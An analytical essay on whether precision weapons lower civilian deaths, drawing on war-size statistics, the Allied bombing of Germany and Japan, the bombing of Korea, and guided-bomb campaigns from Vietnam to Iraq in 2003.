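Medicine and drones could each break the pattern. Medicine helped to lower death rates over the last century. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's estimate that armies once had about three wounded for each soldier killed, and that modern armies have closer to ten. Ukrainian commanders now say that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties die, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. Drones could plausibly have this effect because they can hit wounded soldiers again and endanger rescuers.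 But 70 percent of 302,000 would be about 211,000 killed by drones alone in ten months, more than twice UCDP's minimum for both armies in all of 2025. The war may have become much deadlier, but the commanders' figure more likely describes the worst sectors or is too high.

Drones may also be prolonging the war. CSIS (2025) found that Russian forces were advancing about 50 meters a day in areas such as Kharkiv, compared with 80 meters a day for the British and French on the Somme in 1916. If aerial surveillance keeps both armies from breaking through, the fighting can last for years, and a lower daily rate of loss can still add up to more deaths. This is the expansion view's argument about attrition, applied to soldiers.

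### Why a few huge wars decide the total

A war's size depends on more than weapons, and sizes differ so much that averages are treacherous. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published an analysis of this in 2018. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, sets it out again, using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The 51 largest fit a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate however large they get. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills x people or more is:

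P(X ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

The 0.53 is Clauset's estimated exponent of 1.53 minus one. Under this formula, wars ten times as deadly are about 30 percent as common, so together they cause about three times as many deaths. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more to the total than the step below it.

By the same formula, the kth largest war in a set of 51 typically has about 7,061 × (51/k)^(1/0.53) deaths. For k = 1 this is about 12 million, not far from the 16.6 million battle deaths recorded for the Second World War. Adding up all 51 sizes gives the following shares.

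| Wars in a typical set of 51 | Share of all battle deaths |
|---|---|
| The largest | 58% |
| The second largest | 16% |
| The next eight | 20% |
| The remaining 41 | 6% |

Historical battle deaths are just as unevenly spread across wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths each. Together these wars caused about 3.5 million battle deaths, roughly a fifth of the number in the Second World War.

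Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, and 24 of the 95 wars did. At that rate, one would expect about 8.5 large wars between 1940 and 2003. If better targeting had halved the deaths in every war after 1940, the expected number would be multiplied by 0.5^0.53, or about 0.69, giving 5.9. But chance alone moves a count of this size by about three in either direction, so the actual number, five, is consistent both with technology having halved the deaths and with it having had no effect. A decrease or increase of a fifth would be even harder to detect.

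Clauset asked a similar question about the long peace, the decades without a war between great powers after 1945. Of the simulated histories with unchanging rules, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. The quiet would have to last about another century before it became strong evidence that the rules had changed. Clauset finds the apparent stability a mystery, given how much populations, trade and weapons changed over the period. A moderate effect of weapons could not have been detected in these data, so the apparent stability doesn't show that weapons don't matter.

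In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined. According to Reiter's *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), the book's main finding is that the rate of interstate war has neither risen nor fallen since 1816, apart from local exceptions such as Western Europe after 1945. Braumoeller also found no good evidence that wars had become less deadly, whether measured by total deaths or relative to population. He said that the process of escalation behind two world wars is "still there" (Mershon Center, *What's preventing next world war*).

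Critics question both the measure and the method. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, divide battle deaths by world population, move the possible turning point from 1945 to 1950 and add civil wars. With all three changes, they reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. They also point out that failing to detect a change doesn't prove stability, since the data are equally consistent with wars of more than 5 million deaths having become almost impossible after 1945. *Is War Less Deadly?* uses a newer dataset and ordinary statistics, and finds a flat trend in total deaths and a falling one relative to population. Even a real decline could not be credited to precise weapons without more evidence, because medicine, politics and faster population growth could also explain it.

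Escalation may be a better place to look for technology's effect. Clauset and colleagues examined yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that most of the largest wars grew because the fighting intensified, not because they began intensely or lasted unusually long. In each additional year of a war, there was about a 10 percent chance that the yearly toll would at least double and a 1 percent chance that it would grow tenfold or more. UCDP's figure for Ukraine in 2025 alone, 94,700 deaths including some civilians, exceeds the average battle toll of an entire interstate war since 1946.

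Their model leaves out military capacity, so it can't be used to judge whether faster targeting makes escalation more or less likely. Even a small change in that likelihood would matter a great deal. If faster targeting raised the yearly risk of a tenfold increase in deaths from 1 percent to 2 percent, expected deaths the next year would rise by about 9 percent of the current year's toll. That would offset a cut of roughly 8 percent in deaths per strike.

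## The bombing of Germany, Japan and Korea

Long-run death tolls are too noisy to show the effect of better targeting, so it helps to follow one air force as its aim improved. In 1941, most British crews who flew to Germany at night did not get within five miles of their targets. By the end of 1944, they could hit an oil plant, sometimes through cloud. Contrary to the protective view, German cities suffered far more over those years, and the deadliest raids came after the bombers had learned to find them.

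The force also grew and the war changed, so the death toll alone can't show why. But British commanders argued about their targets in writing, so we can compare what they could hit with what they wanted to hit. The American bombing of Japan and Korea adds two cases in which a force changed its targets but kept the same aircraft.

### Why Britain turned to cities

Before the war, the RAF designed Bomber Command, its long-range bomber force, for precise attacks on important industrial targets. Losses in daylight raids were too high, reaching 50 percent according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, so the crews switched to flying at night. German fighters seldom found them in the dark, but the crews could seldom find the factories they were meant to bomb.

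British planners were slow to accept how seldom bombers hit their targets. In January 1941 the Air Staff, which set policy for the RAF, adopted a plan to destroy the plants that made Germany's synthetic oil. The plan assumed that half the bombers would find their target and that the aiming error on moonlit nights would be no more than 300 yards. Photographs taken on Christmas Eve 1940 had already shown no major damage at two oil plants in Gelsenkirchen that 296 aircraft had supposedly attacked. By April the staff thought the error was nearer 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best conditions.

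In August 1941 David Bensusan Butt, a member of the War Cabinet secretariat, checked the crews' claims against 633 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Overall, it was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. A third of the aircraft dispatched had not claimed an attack, so only about two in nine of those dispatched got within five miles. If the errors of the aircraft that claimed an attack followed a bell curve, their CEP was about six and a half miles.

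Several commanders disputed the Butt Report. Robert Saundby, a senior officer at Bomber Command, said that the summer's weather had been unusually bad and suspected that squadrons gave their cameras to the crews they trusted least. Nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. These doubts are reasonable, but correcting for them would not have made the plan workable. Even if three times as many crews in the Ruhr had come within five miles of their target rail yards as Butt estimated, most would still have been farther away.

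This is the best evidence for Meilinger's argument that poor aim pushed Britain into bombing cities. Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, wrote in July 1941 that the best economic target was "not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". A city was about the smallest target Bomber Command could hope to hit, and on many nights it failed to hit the city.

But bombing cities had strong support before Butt's report. In 1940 Portal, then head of Bomber Command, concluded that German attacks justified destroying German towns and that doing so might be one of Britain's most useful options. That December, his successor's crews tried, with little success, to concentrate their bombs on the middle of Mannheim. In May 1941 Lord Trenchard, a former chief of the RAF, argued that 99 percent of bombs aimed at ships would fall in the sea, while 99 percent of those aimed at a German city would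 help to destroy German morale. In June the chiefs of the three armed services agreed that German civilian morale was the enemy's most vulnerable point, but they held back, mainly because Bomber Command was too small. Butt's figures discredited the alternative to a policy that many of these men already favored.

The Air Staff then tried to calculate how much bombing a city could take, based on German raids on Britain. At Coventry in November 1940, the Germans dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 people. By the staff's index, which took into account both damage to gas mains and fear among workers, activity in the city was down 63 percent the next morning and took 35 days to recover. The staff estimated that six such raids would put a city beyond recovery. They listed 43 German towns with some 15 million people and asked for 4,000 heavy bombers. Portal told Churchill in September that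 a force of this size could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that it was "very disputable" whether bombing alone could be decisive.

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, its primary target. The next day Portal clarified in writing that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Arthur Harris, the commander most closely associated with area bombing, took over Bomber Command eight days after the directive.

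The directive came as crews were getting their first modern navigation aid. Three stations in Britain sent out radio pulses, and a navigator with a receiver called Gee could work out the aircraft's position from the intervals between them. The Air Ministry expected the Germans to start jamming it within six months. It listed some oil, rubber and power plants in case Gee made precise attacks possible again. But Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, had proposed using Gee first for concentrated fire raids on industrial cities, and second for attacks on precise targets on nights when conditions were really favorable.

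Gee was too inaccurate for either purpose over the Ruhr, so Harris looked for a target that was easier to hit. He chose Lübeck, an old Baltic port with weak defenses and narrow streets of timbered houses. On the night of 28 March 1942 he sent 234 aircraft there with about 300 tons of bombs, nearly half of them incendiaries. The fires destroyed 1,425 buildings and killed 312 people, and more than 90 percent of the buildings destroyed or badly damaged were homes. A month later Bomber Command raided Rostock on four nights. Most crews bombed the town, while 55 aircraft attacked the Heinkel aircraft factory from low level. The raids destroyed 70 percent of the old town, but the factory was back at full output within three days.

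### Better aim and the raids of 1943

Much better aids arrived the following winter. With Oboe, which entered service in December 1942, ground stations in Britain tracked an aircraft by radar and sent the pilot sound signals that showed when it strayed from its path and when it had reached its destination. Oboe could guide only a few aircraft at a time, and the curve of the earth limited its range. H2S, which followed in January 1943, was a radar set inside the bomber. Because water, open country and buildings reflect radio waves differently, it could draw a rough map of the ground below on a screen. H2S worked at any distance from Britain, but the screen took great skill to read.

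Neither device could guide several hundred crews to one spot, so a few specialist crews found the target and dropped colored flares, called target indicators, for everyone else to aim at. The method depended heavily on those few crews. When five of nine Oboe-equipped planes turned back from a raid on Duisburg in March 1943, the rest of the force scattered its bombs over a wide area of the Ruhr.

The CEP formula shows why navigation aids of this quality made it practical to destroy a city but not a single factory. With the CEP of six and a half miles that Butt's figures imply, about 4 percent of bombs would land within a mile and a half of a city's center, compared with 79 percent if the CEP fell to one mile. The share landing within 300 yards of a factory would rise from about 0.05 percent to 2 percent, which is a greater proportional gain but still few hits for a raid.

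The British official historians, Webster and Frankland (1961), make a similar judgment about 1943 in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*. They describe Oboe, H2S and target indicators together as the basis of that year's great advance in area bombing, but give equal credit to the growth of the force. Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft with crews ready on an average day at the start of 1943 and 974 in March 1944. The number of Lancasters, its best heavy bomber, rose from about 170 to 594. Because strike volume and harm per strike were both rising, it isn't possible to say how much of the destruction came from aim alone.

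Hamburg was hit hardest. It lies on a broad river near the coast, which made it relatively easy to pick out on H2S radar. In a series of night raids in late July and early August 1943, the RAF destroyed about a third of the city's houses, and on one hot, dry night the fires merged into a firestorm. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that more such attacks might bring a rapid end to the war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey repeated German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead. Later research puts the number at about 35,000 to 40,000.

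Deaths per ton of bombs sometimes fell even as aim improved. In 1942, bombing killed about one person per ton in Lübeck. In October 1944 the RAF dropped more than 4,500 tons on Essen in one night and sent another 771 crews a day and a half later. The two raids killed about 1,400 people, fewer than one for every three tons. The crews had much better equipment by then, but earlier raids had left little in Essen to burn.

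Webster and Frankland stress that most crews in 1943 still could not bomb precisely at night. The exceptions were small specialist units such as 617 Squadron, which broke the Möhne and Eder dams that May. Portal seems to have regretted this limit, writing in December 1943 that the war would already have been won if a quarter of the bombs dropped on Germany could have gone to any one of several kinds of target, such as oil or ball bearings.

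Harris did not share the regret. He called people who believed in such key targets "panacea mongers", and held that only destroying all the major cities would stop German industry. In late 1943 the Air Staff asked him to direct more of his area raids at towns that made aircraft and aircraft parts, above all Schweinfurt, the center of the ball-bearing industry. This would have required little extra accuracy, since his crews would still have been bombing a town at night. Schweinfurt became a test case, and Harris did not attack it until February 1944. Poor aim can explain why the RAF bombed towns in 1943, but not why Harris chose the towns he did.

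### What the Bombing Survey found

The American government set up the Bombing Survey in November 1944, with posts for 300 civilians and 850 military staff. Its teams followed close behind the advancing armies. They inspected several hundred factories, cities and districts, searched for records, and questioned thousands of Germans, including most of the surviving leaders. The Survey produced some 200 reports, but its teams could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, and its British figures were preliminary.

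The results weakened the case for area bombing. In ten German cities that the RAF had raided before the autumn of 1944, production fell moderately after each raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood around the edges of the cities, so bombs that burned the centres left them fairly undamaged. Interviewers who questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany about the raids found that morale had fallen and most wanted the war over, but they kept working because the police state gave them little chance to do anything else. The heavier raids that began in the autumn of 1944 did disrupt industry in the areas they hit.

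The Survey's total of about 300,000 civilians killed is probably too low. The historian Richard Overy estimates roughly 353,000 in *The Bombing War* (2013). West German official estimates from the 1950s were about 600,000, partly because they included refugees, foreign workers and prisoners of war. Death tolls for single raids, however, have often been revised downward. Some claims put the toll in Dresden in the hundreds of thousands, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died there.

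American bombing accuracy reached its wartime peak in February 1945, the month Dresden burned. On 3 February almost 1,000 American bombers attacked the center of Berlin. On the night of 13 February nearly 800 British bombers attacked the old center of Dresden. American crews followed in daylight, aiming at the rail yards through cloud and smoke, and some got lost and bombed Prague.

The record accuracy is consistent with the ruined cities because the measure covers only American bombs aimed at precision targets. Raids on city centers do not lower it, so an air force could improve its score every month while sending more and more of its bombers to burn towns.

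### Oil or cities, 1944–45

By the autumn of 1944 Bomber Command could do much of what it had failed to do in 1941. The Allies had won control of the air over Germany, so heavy bombers could fly there by day with fighter escorts. The liberation of France and Belgium wrecked the German early-warning system and let the Allies move their radio stations much closer to the targets. A new aid called G-H let crews bomb in bad weather. In December the RAF sent out 15,333 aircraft and lost 135, or 0.9 percent.

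On 14 September Portal and the American air commander received joint orders that put oil first, because the German army and air force were running short of fuel. In June Harris had resisted an order to attack synthetic oil plants, according to *Oil and the Climax*, a chapter of a history of the RAF in the war. In October Bomber Command aimed about 4,100 short tons at oil targets, according to *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, a squadron history site. On one night that month it dropped about 5,100 short tons on the city of Duisburg, which more than 1,000 aircraft had already bombed that day.

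On 1 November the Air Staff tightened the orders, requiring area raids to help destroy the oil industry or other specific objectives. Portal asked Harris why he had just bombed Cologne when there were more important targets. Their argument, recorded in Harris and Portal (1944), *Correspondence, 1944-1945*, went on until 25 January. Harris replied that his crews had virtually destroyed 45 of Germany's 60 leading cities and were destroying two or three more each month. He listed the cities left to destroy, including Magdeburg, Leipzig, Chemnitz and Dresden.

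In November 1944 Bomber Command dropped 14,312 tons of bombs on oil plants, 27 percent of its tonnage on Germany. The remaining 38,533 tons went to other targets, "towns in particular" as *Oil and the Climax* puts it. Over November and December together, fewer than one sortie in four went to oil and about 40 percent went to pure area raids. The Coventry formula of 1941 had implied that destroying all 43 towns, with their 15 million people, would take one ton for every 800 people, six times over. Bomber Command dropped almost half that tonnage in November alone, and Germany fought on for five more months.

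Harris also had practical objections. Harris (1944), *Letter, Bert Harris to Charles Portal, 12/12/44*, cites his own researchers' estimate that knocking out the oil plants in the western theater and keeping them out of action would take 56,000 sorties and 226,000 tons of bombs, more than three and a half months of Bomber Command's entire effort at December's rate of flying. Portal (1944), *Letter, Charles Portal to Arthur Harris, 22/12/44*, went through the estimates in detail and added that he was disappointed that Harris seemed unable to put his heart into attacking oil. In January Harris raised the possibility of resigning. Portal would not let him resign, but would not flatly order him to attack particular targets either.

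Harris looks less stubborn in the monthly figures than in the letters. From November onward, his force dropped a greater tonnage of bombs on oil targets every month than the Britain-based US Eighth Air Force. The table gives the figures in short tons, from *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*.

| Month | RAF Bomber Command | US Eighth Air Force | US Fifteenth Air Force (based in Italy) |
|---|---|---|---|
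| September 1944 | 4,488 | 7,495 | 1,829 |
| October 1944 | 4,088 | 4,462 | 2,515 |
| November 1944 | 16,029 | 15,884 | 4,168 |
| December 1944 | 5,722 | 2,937 | 6,226 |
| January 1945 | 10,114 | 3,537 | 2,023 |
| February 1945 | 15,749 | 6,161 | 4,362 |

These figures count the tons of bombs aimed at oil plants, and many of the bombs missed. Harris was right that the plants were hard to hit. Davis (2006), in *Bombing the European Axis Powers*, a database of the raids, warns that an entry for an attack on Ludwigshafen through solid cloud may include bombs that fell on Mannheim, across the river, or on open country. Cloud also spoiled several Canadian raids on plants in the Ruhr, and smoke could make bombing less accurate by day than by night.

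Harris probably overestimated the tonnage needed against oil. The three air forces aimed about 93,000 short tons at it from November through February, well under half of his estimate. The output of the five main synthetic plants fell from 46,750 tons in January to 11,260 in March and 730 in April. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, the Germans were in much worse condition in early 1945 than the Allies realized and had quickly run out of gasoline during their winter offensive. Speer had expected bad weather to give the plants time for repairs, but G-H let the bombing continue through it.

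The dispute is the clearest wartime test of whether better aim would spare cities, since the same aircraft, crews and radio aids could now serve either policy. Bomber Command used G-H to bomb oil plants in poor weather, but also to bomb small towns such as Solingen, Trier and Wesel, which had been hard to find before. Mosquitoes, among the most accurate bombers in the force, raided Berlin on about 170 nights, often in small numbers, partly to set off the sirens and keep workers awake. Greater capacity made all these attacks possible, but the commander's beliefs largely decided how it was divided among targets, which fits the intent view.

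But Portal wanted to end the war sooner, not to protect civilians, and he thought attacking oil was the way to do it. His orders still allowed area raids when the weather ruled out precise ones, and the oil plants of the Ruhr lay among towns. On 26 January 1945 Portal (1945) wrote in *Minute, Charles Portal to Norman Bottomley, 26/1/45* that the time was not right for attacks on Berlin and that oil must stay the priority. Yet the order that led to the bombing of Dresden came from the side that had argued for oil. The next day Bottomley, Portal's deputy, told Harris to attack Berlin, Dresden, Leipzig and Chemnitz when the oil campaign allowed. Soviet armies were advancing into eastern Germany, Churchill was pressing for action there, and raids on cities full of refugees and troops would spread confusion behind the front.

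If Portal had won the argument completely, fewer bombs would have fallen on city centers. The number of lives saved would have depended on where the misses landed and whether the war ended sooner. Neither man's letters suggest that he was trying to limit civilian deaths, and a force without that goal has little reason to use better accuracy to kill fewer civilians.

### Japan

The American air forces entered the war convinced that they should attack specific industries in daylight. They mostly did so in Europe but gave up the approach in Japan within four months. From November 1944, B-29 bombers based in the Mariana Islands attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet. Very strong winds at that height and constant cloud made the bombing inaccurate, and fewer than 10 percent of the bombs hit the target areas, according to the Bombing Survey's report on the Pacific war.

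On the night of 9 March 1945 Curtis LeMay, who had taken command in January, sent B-29s loaded with incendiaries to Tokyo at an average height of about 7,000 feet. Flying lower let them carry more bombs, and the Japanese had few night fighters to stop them. They dropped 1,667 tons and burned out about 15 square miles of the most crowded part of the city. At least 80,000 people died, and many historians put the number at 100,000, or about 50 to 60 deaths per ton of bombs. Within ten days the B-29s had burned large parts of Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe.

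So far, the bombing of Japan supports the argument about poor aim. LeMay was failing to hit factories and was under pressure to produce results, and firebombing did not require precision. Commanders also argued that much of Japan's war production took place in small workshops scattered among houses, and that no bombsight was accurate enough to hit only the workshops.

Bombing accuracy improved over the following months, while the firebombing of cities continued. LeMay's crews also attacked factories by day from 20,000 feet or lower and put 35 to 40 percent of their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aim point, about twice the wartime average in Europe. One group of B-29s received a new radar that let it hit oil refineries at night. The other groups finished firebombing Japan's largest cities by mid-June and moved on to smaller ones. The tonnage dropped each month rose from 13,800 in March to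 42,700 in July.

Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands, including 104,000 tons (65 percent) on 66 urban areas. They dropped 14,150 tons on aircraft factories and 10,600 on oil refineries. The Survey estimated that the bombing killed about 330,000 people, including those who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other estimates range from about 240,000 to 900,000.

The expansion view explains the last stage best. Once LeMay's force had burned the cities it had set out to burn, it had more aircraft, more bombs and hardly any opposition, so it went down the list to places that nobody would have thought worth a raid in March. But this expansion depended on a decision, made when aim was poor and not reversed when aim improved, that a Japanese city was itself a proper target.

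### Korea

The United States entered the Korean War with a rule against burning cities, and abandoned it in under five months. In July 1950 Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the B-29s there, wanted to burn North Korea's main industrial cities as he had seen LeMay do in Japan. Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces, refused, saying his instructions did not allow it. The government in Washington worried about how fire raids would look to the rest of the world. MacArthur let O'Donnell use high explosive against military targets in the same cities, and accepted that some bombs would miss and kill people.

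Chinese troops entered the war in October and began to push MacArthur's forces back. On 5 November MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy every "installation, factory, city, and village" between the front and the Chinese border, apart from the hydroelectric plants and a port close to the Soviet Union. Three days later dozens of B-29s dropped incendiaries on Sinuiju, a border city. The same bombers had flown under the earlier rule, with the same bombsights and largely the same crews.

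Poor aim can't explain this change. Bomber crews had been hitting North Korean factories since the summer, with little opposition, and by late September the Americans thought they had destroyed nearly all the important ones. That autumn B-29 crews were also steering a few bombs onto bridges by radio. But the war had started to go badly, and the change fits the political scientist Alexander Downes's theory that governments start attacking civilians when they become desperate.

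MacArthur's staff did offer a military reason, which was that Chinese soldiers would need shelter in the coming winter and any building could provide it. That reasoning made a village a target because of who might sleep there, much as Dorsey and Moffett fear that software will make homes targets because of who lives in them. In 1950 a general widened the definition of a target by order, without any software, and the bombers were already able to carry out that order.

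Nobody has a reliable count of how many North Koreans the bombing killed. Estimates of civilian deaths in the war reach the high hundreds of thousands or more, and they do not separate deaths from bombing from those caused by ground fighting, massacres, hunger and cold. The change in orders can therefore be dated almost to the hour, but the change in harm per strike, which a proper test of the intent view would need, cannot be measured.

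In 1951 the B-29s received a radio navigation system that allowed them to bomb accurately at night and through cloud, but Washington did not go back to the rules of July 1950. In June 1952 American aircraft attacked the hydroelectric plants that MacArthur had spared and blacked out much of North Korea. In May 1953 fighter-bombers, which could hit small targets from low level, broke several irrigation dams. The floods washed away roads and railways and ruined rice fields just after planting. Counts of people killed by bombs would leave out most deaths from a lost harvest.

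## Guided bombs from Vietnam to Iraq, 1972–2003

Air forces got better at hitting targets in Germany, Japan and Korea but made little effort to spare civilians. By 1991 the United States was trying to spare them and had guided bombs to help. Between 1991 and 2003 it led four large air wars, each with a stated policy of attacking military targets and limiting civilian deaths. The guided share of the weapons used rose from 8 percent to about two-thirds over that period. If the protective view is right, each strike should have killed fewer civilians as that share grew, but the rough figures available mostly suggest the opposite.

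### How guided bombs find their targets

A laser-guided bomb flies toward a spot of light. Someone in the aircraft, in a second aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the beam pulses in a code that the bomb recognizes. A detector in the bomb's nose, divided into four quarters, picks up the reflected light. If one quarter receives more light than the others, the bomb is heading to one side of the spot, and its fins steer it until the four are equal. The method is very accurate, but cloud, smoke or dust can hide the spot, and someone has to keep the beam on the target until the bomb lands.

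Satellite guidance removed both limits. The crew loads the target's coordinates into a bomb fitted with a JDAM tail kit before releasing it. A receiver in the tail works out the bomb's position by timing signals from several satellites, and motion sensors track it between fixes or if the signals fail. One aircraft can release many such bombs in a single pass, each at a different target, and leave. They are cheaper than laser-guided bombs, though somewhat less accurate. *AFGHANISTAN* (Pearce, 2002) gives CEPs of 3 to 8 meters for laser guidance and 10 to 13 meters for satellite guidance.

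A laser-guided bomb usually goes to something a person is looking at, while a satellite-guided bomb goes to a set of coordinates. In May 1999 American planners using poor maps mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for their intended target, and an American bomber hit it with satellite-guided bombs, killing three people.

Greater accuracy allowed forces to use smaller bombs, but they often kept using big ones. Conetta (2004), in *Disappearing the Dead*, counts 5,119 bombs of 2,000 pounds dropped on Iraq in 2003, nearly all of them guided. A bomb of that size destroys or kills almost everything within 35 meters, compared with 20 meters for a 500-pound bomb. By the CEP formula, a satellite-guided bomb with its tested CEP of 10.3 meters lands within 20 meters of the aim point 93 percent of the time, and within 35 meters almost always. The heavier bomb therefore raises the chance that the target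 is within the destructive radius by about 7 percentage points, but it devastates three times the area. Conetta argues that the explosive power of these bombs made up for what satellite guidance lacked in precision. Air forces had less choice than this comparison suggests, since satellite kits for 500-pound bombs entered service only in 2004, and a reinforced building may need a heavy bomb.

### Deaths per thousand weapons

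No one has counted strikes consistently across these wars, so the best available measure is civilian deaths per thousand weapons. The table excludes later deaths from disease or unexploded bombs.

| Air war | Guided share | Weapons dropped | Civilian deaths | Deaths per thousand weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam, December 1972 | very small | roughly 53,000–80,000 | 1,624 | 20–30 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 8% | about 227,000 | 3,200–3,500 | 14–15 |
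| Kosovo and Serbia, 1999 | about a third | 23,000 | about 500 | 22 |
| Afghanistan, late 2001 | 60–65% | 12,000 | 1,000–1,300 | 83–108 |
| Iraq, March–April 2003 | 65–68% | 29,199 | at least 3,240, mostly in ground fighting | unknown for air strikes |

The Vietnamese row covers Linebacker II, eleven days of raids around Hanoi and Haiphong. American aircraft, mainly B-52s, dropped about 20,000 tons, and the number of bombs is an estimate that assumes each weighed 500 to 750 pounds. The death toll comes from the North Vietnamese government. Hanoi had already evacuated many of its people, which reduced the toll. Laser-guided bombs had been most effective earlier that year, against bridges, but there is no reliable count of civilian deaths for those months.

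The 1991 weapon count comes from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study. Most of the guided shares, and the 2003 total, come from Human Rights Watch's *Off Target*. Traynor's *Afghans Still Dying* gives 500 dead in Kosovo and 3,200 in Iraq in 1991, while the demographer Beth Daponte puts the 1991 Iraqi figure at 3,500. For 2003, the Associated Press surveyed about half of Iraq's hospitals and found 3,240 civilian deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. If air strikes caused a tenth of those deaths, the rate was 11 deaths per thousand weapons, and if they caused a third, it was 37.

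Some other estimates differ widely. John Heidenrich, a former US intelligence analyst, thought that fewer than 1,000 civilians died in Iraq in 1991, while Daponte's first estimate was 13,000, so the rate could be anywhere from 4 to 57. Yugoslav officials claimed at least 1,200 dead in 1999, which would make the 1999 rate 52.

A rate per weapon also makes inaccurate forces look less deadly to civilians, because every bomb that lands in an empty field lowers it. Suppose fifty unguided bombs destroy a bridge and kill five civilians, and a single guided bomb would have destroyed it and killed one. With the guided bomb, civilian deaths per bomb rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, although four fewer civilians die. Bombs dropped on soldiers in the desert, as most were in 1991, also lower the rate. A rising rate is therefore compatible with the protective view if the attacker was bombing similar targets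 and killed fewer civilians overall.

The United States and its allies used about the same number of guided weapons in Afghanistan as in Yugoslavia. A third of the 23,000 weapons used against Yugoslavia were guided, or about 7,700, compared with 60 to 65 percent of the 12,000 used in Afghanistan, or 7,200 to 7,800. They dropped some 10,000 fewer unguided weapons in Afghanistan than in Yugoslavia, yet at least twice as many civilians died.

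### Why Afghanistan was worse than Kosovo

In January 2002, Carl Conetta, an analyst at a small American think tank called the Project on Defense Alternatives, asked why fewer bombs had killed more civilians in Afghanistan than in Kosovo. His *Operation Enduring Freedom* (Conetta 2002) put the rate of civilian deaths in Afghanistan at perhaps four times Kosovo's. That September, his *The “New Warfare” and the New American Calculus of War* (Conetta 2002) lowered the estimate, putting Afghanistan's rate higher than Kosovo's "probably by a factor of two or three".

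The Afghan count rests on news reports, as does a rival count of 3,767 deaths by the economist Marc Herold. The American Journalism Review criticized both studies for not separating careful reconstructions of a bombing from second-hand stories. Conetta later tried to weigh sources by reliability and screen out likely fighters, which roughly halved the total for Afghanistan and Iraq together. The size of the gap with Kosovo is uncertain, but the Afghan rate was probably higher. At Kosovo's rate, only about 260 Afghan civilians would have died, and field workers from the campaign group Global Exchange had listed 812 by July 2002. The Afghan rate also looks higher when measured per flight instead of per weapon, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Air War Like No Other* puts the number of sorties up to the fall of the main Afghan cities at about half the Kosovo total.

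One of several reasons Conetta gave was that the Americans had relied more on satellite-guided bombs and less on laser-guided ones, which might have enlarged the circle in which half the bombs fell from 2,100 to 3,300 square feet. That can explain very little, because far more of the bombs in Kosovo were unguided, and those missed by much more.

Another reason was cluster bombs, which open in the air and scatter bomblets over about 5,000 square meters. The Americans dropped about 1,200, containing some 240,000 bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Fatally Flawed* (2002) reports at least 25 confirmed civilian deaths during cluster strikes in or near populated places. Its investigators did not try to find every case, but they would have had to miss the great majority for cluster bombs to account for the 500 to 800 more deaths in Afghanistan than in Kosovo. The comparison excludes people killed later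 by bomblets that had failed to explode.

This leaves the choice of targets and the intelligence behind it. According to Human Rights Watch, the campaign against Yugoslavia opened with attacks on fixed targets that NATO had selected beforehand, nearly all with guided weapons. Its aim was to make Milosevic give way. In Afghanistan the United States wanted to overthrow the Taliban and kill al-Qaeda's leaders, so it bombed the houses where it believed they were. Some of its information came from Afghan allies who, on several reported occasions, tricked American forces into attacking their rivals. The United States also had fewer partners who might object to its targets. In 1999 the French had resisted bombing the headquarters of Yugoslavia's ruling party, where NATO planners expected as many as 250 civilian casualties in nearby apartments.

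Conetta's general claim is that the aims of bombing had grown "in lockstep" with accuracy. Conetta (2017) restates this, arguing that air forces "spend down" their improved safety by attacking less safe targets. This gives the expansion view a mechanism, and Afghanistan fits it, though imperfectly. Better aim made the war quicker to start and easier to fight from a distance, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have led Washington to overthrow the Taliban with whatever weapons it had.

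The evidence that precision leads to more wars is weaker. Conetta notes that American operations killed about 50,000 people between the first Gulf War and early 2004, compared with about 2,000 from 1976 to 1989. Of those 50,000, 15,000 to 20,000 died in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. Most of the others presumably died in the 1991 war, when 92 percent of the bombs were unguided. Conetta also names the end of the Cold War as a cause, since it removed the danger that a regional war would turn nuclear. Its effect can't be separated from that of precision using these figures.

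### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The 2003 invasion of Iraq allows a cleaner comparison because the same air forces attacked two kinds of target with the same weapons in the same three weeks. Human Rights Watch sent three researchers, including a military analyst and a lawyer, to ten Iraqi cities between April and June. They examined craters and weapon fragments, read hospital records and interviewed survivors.

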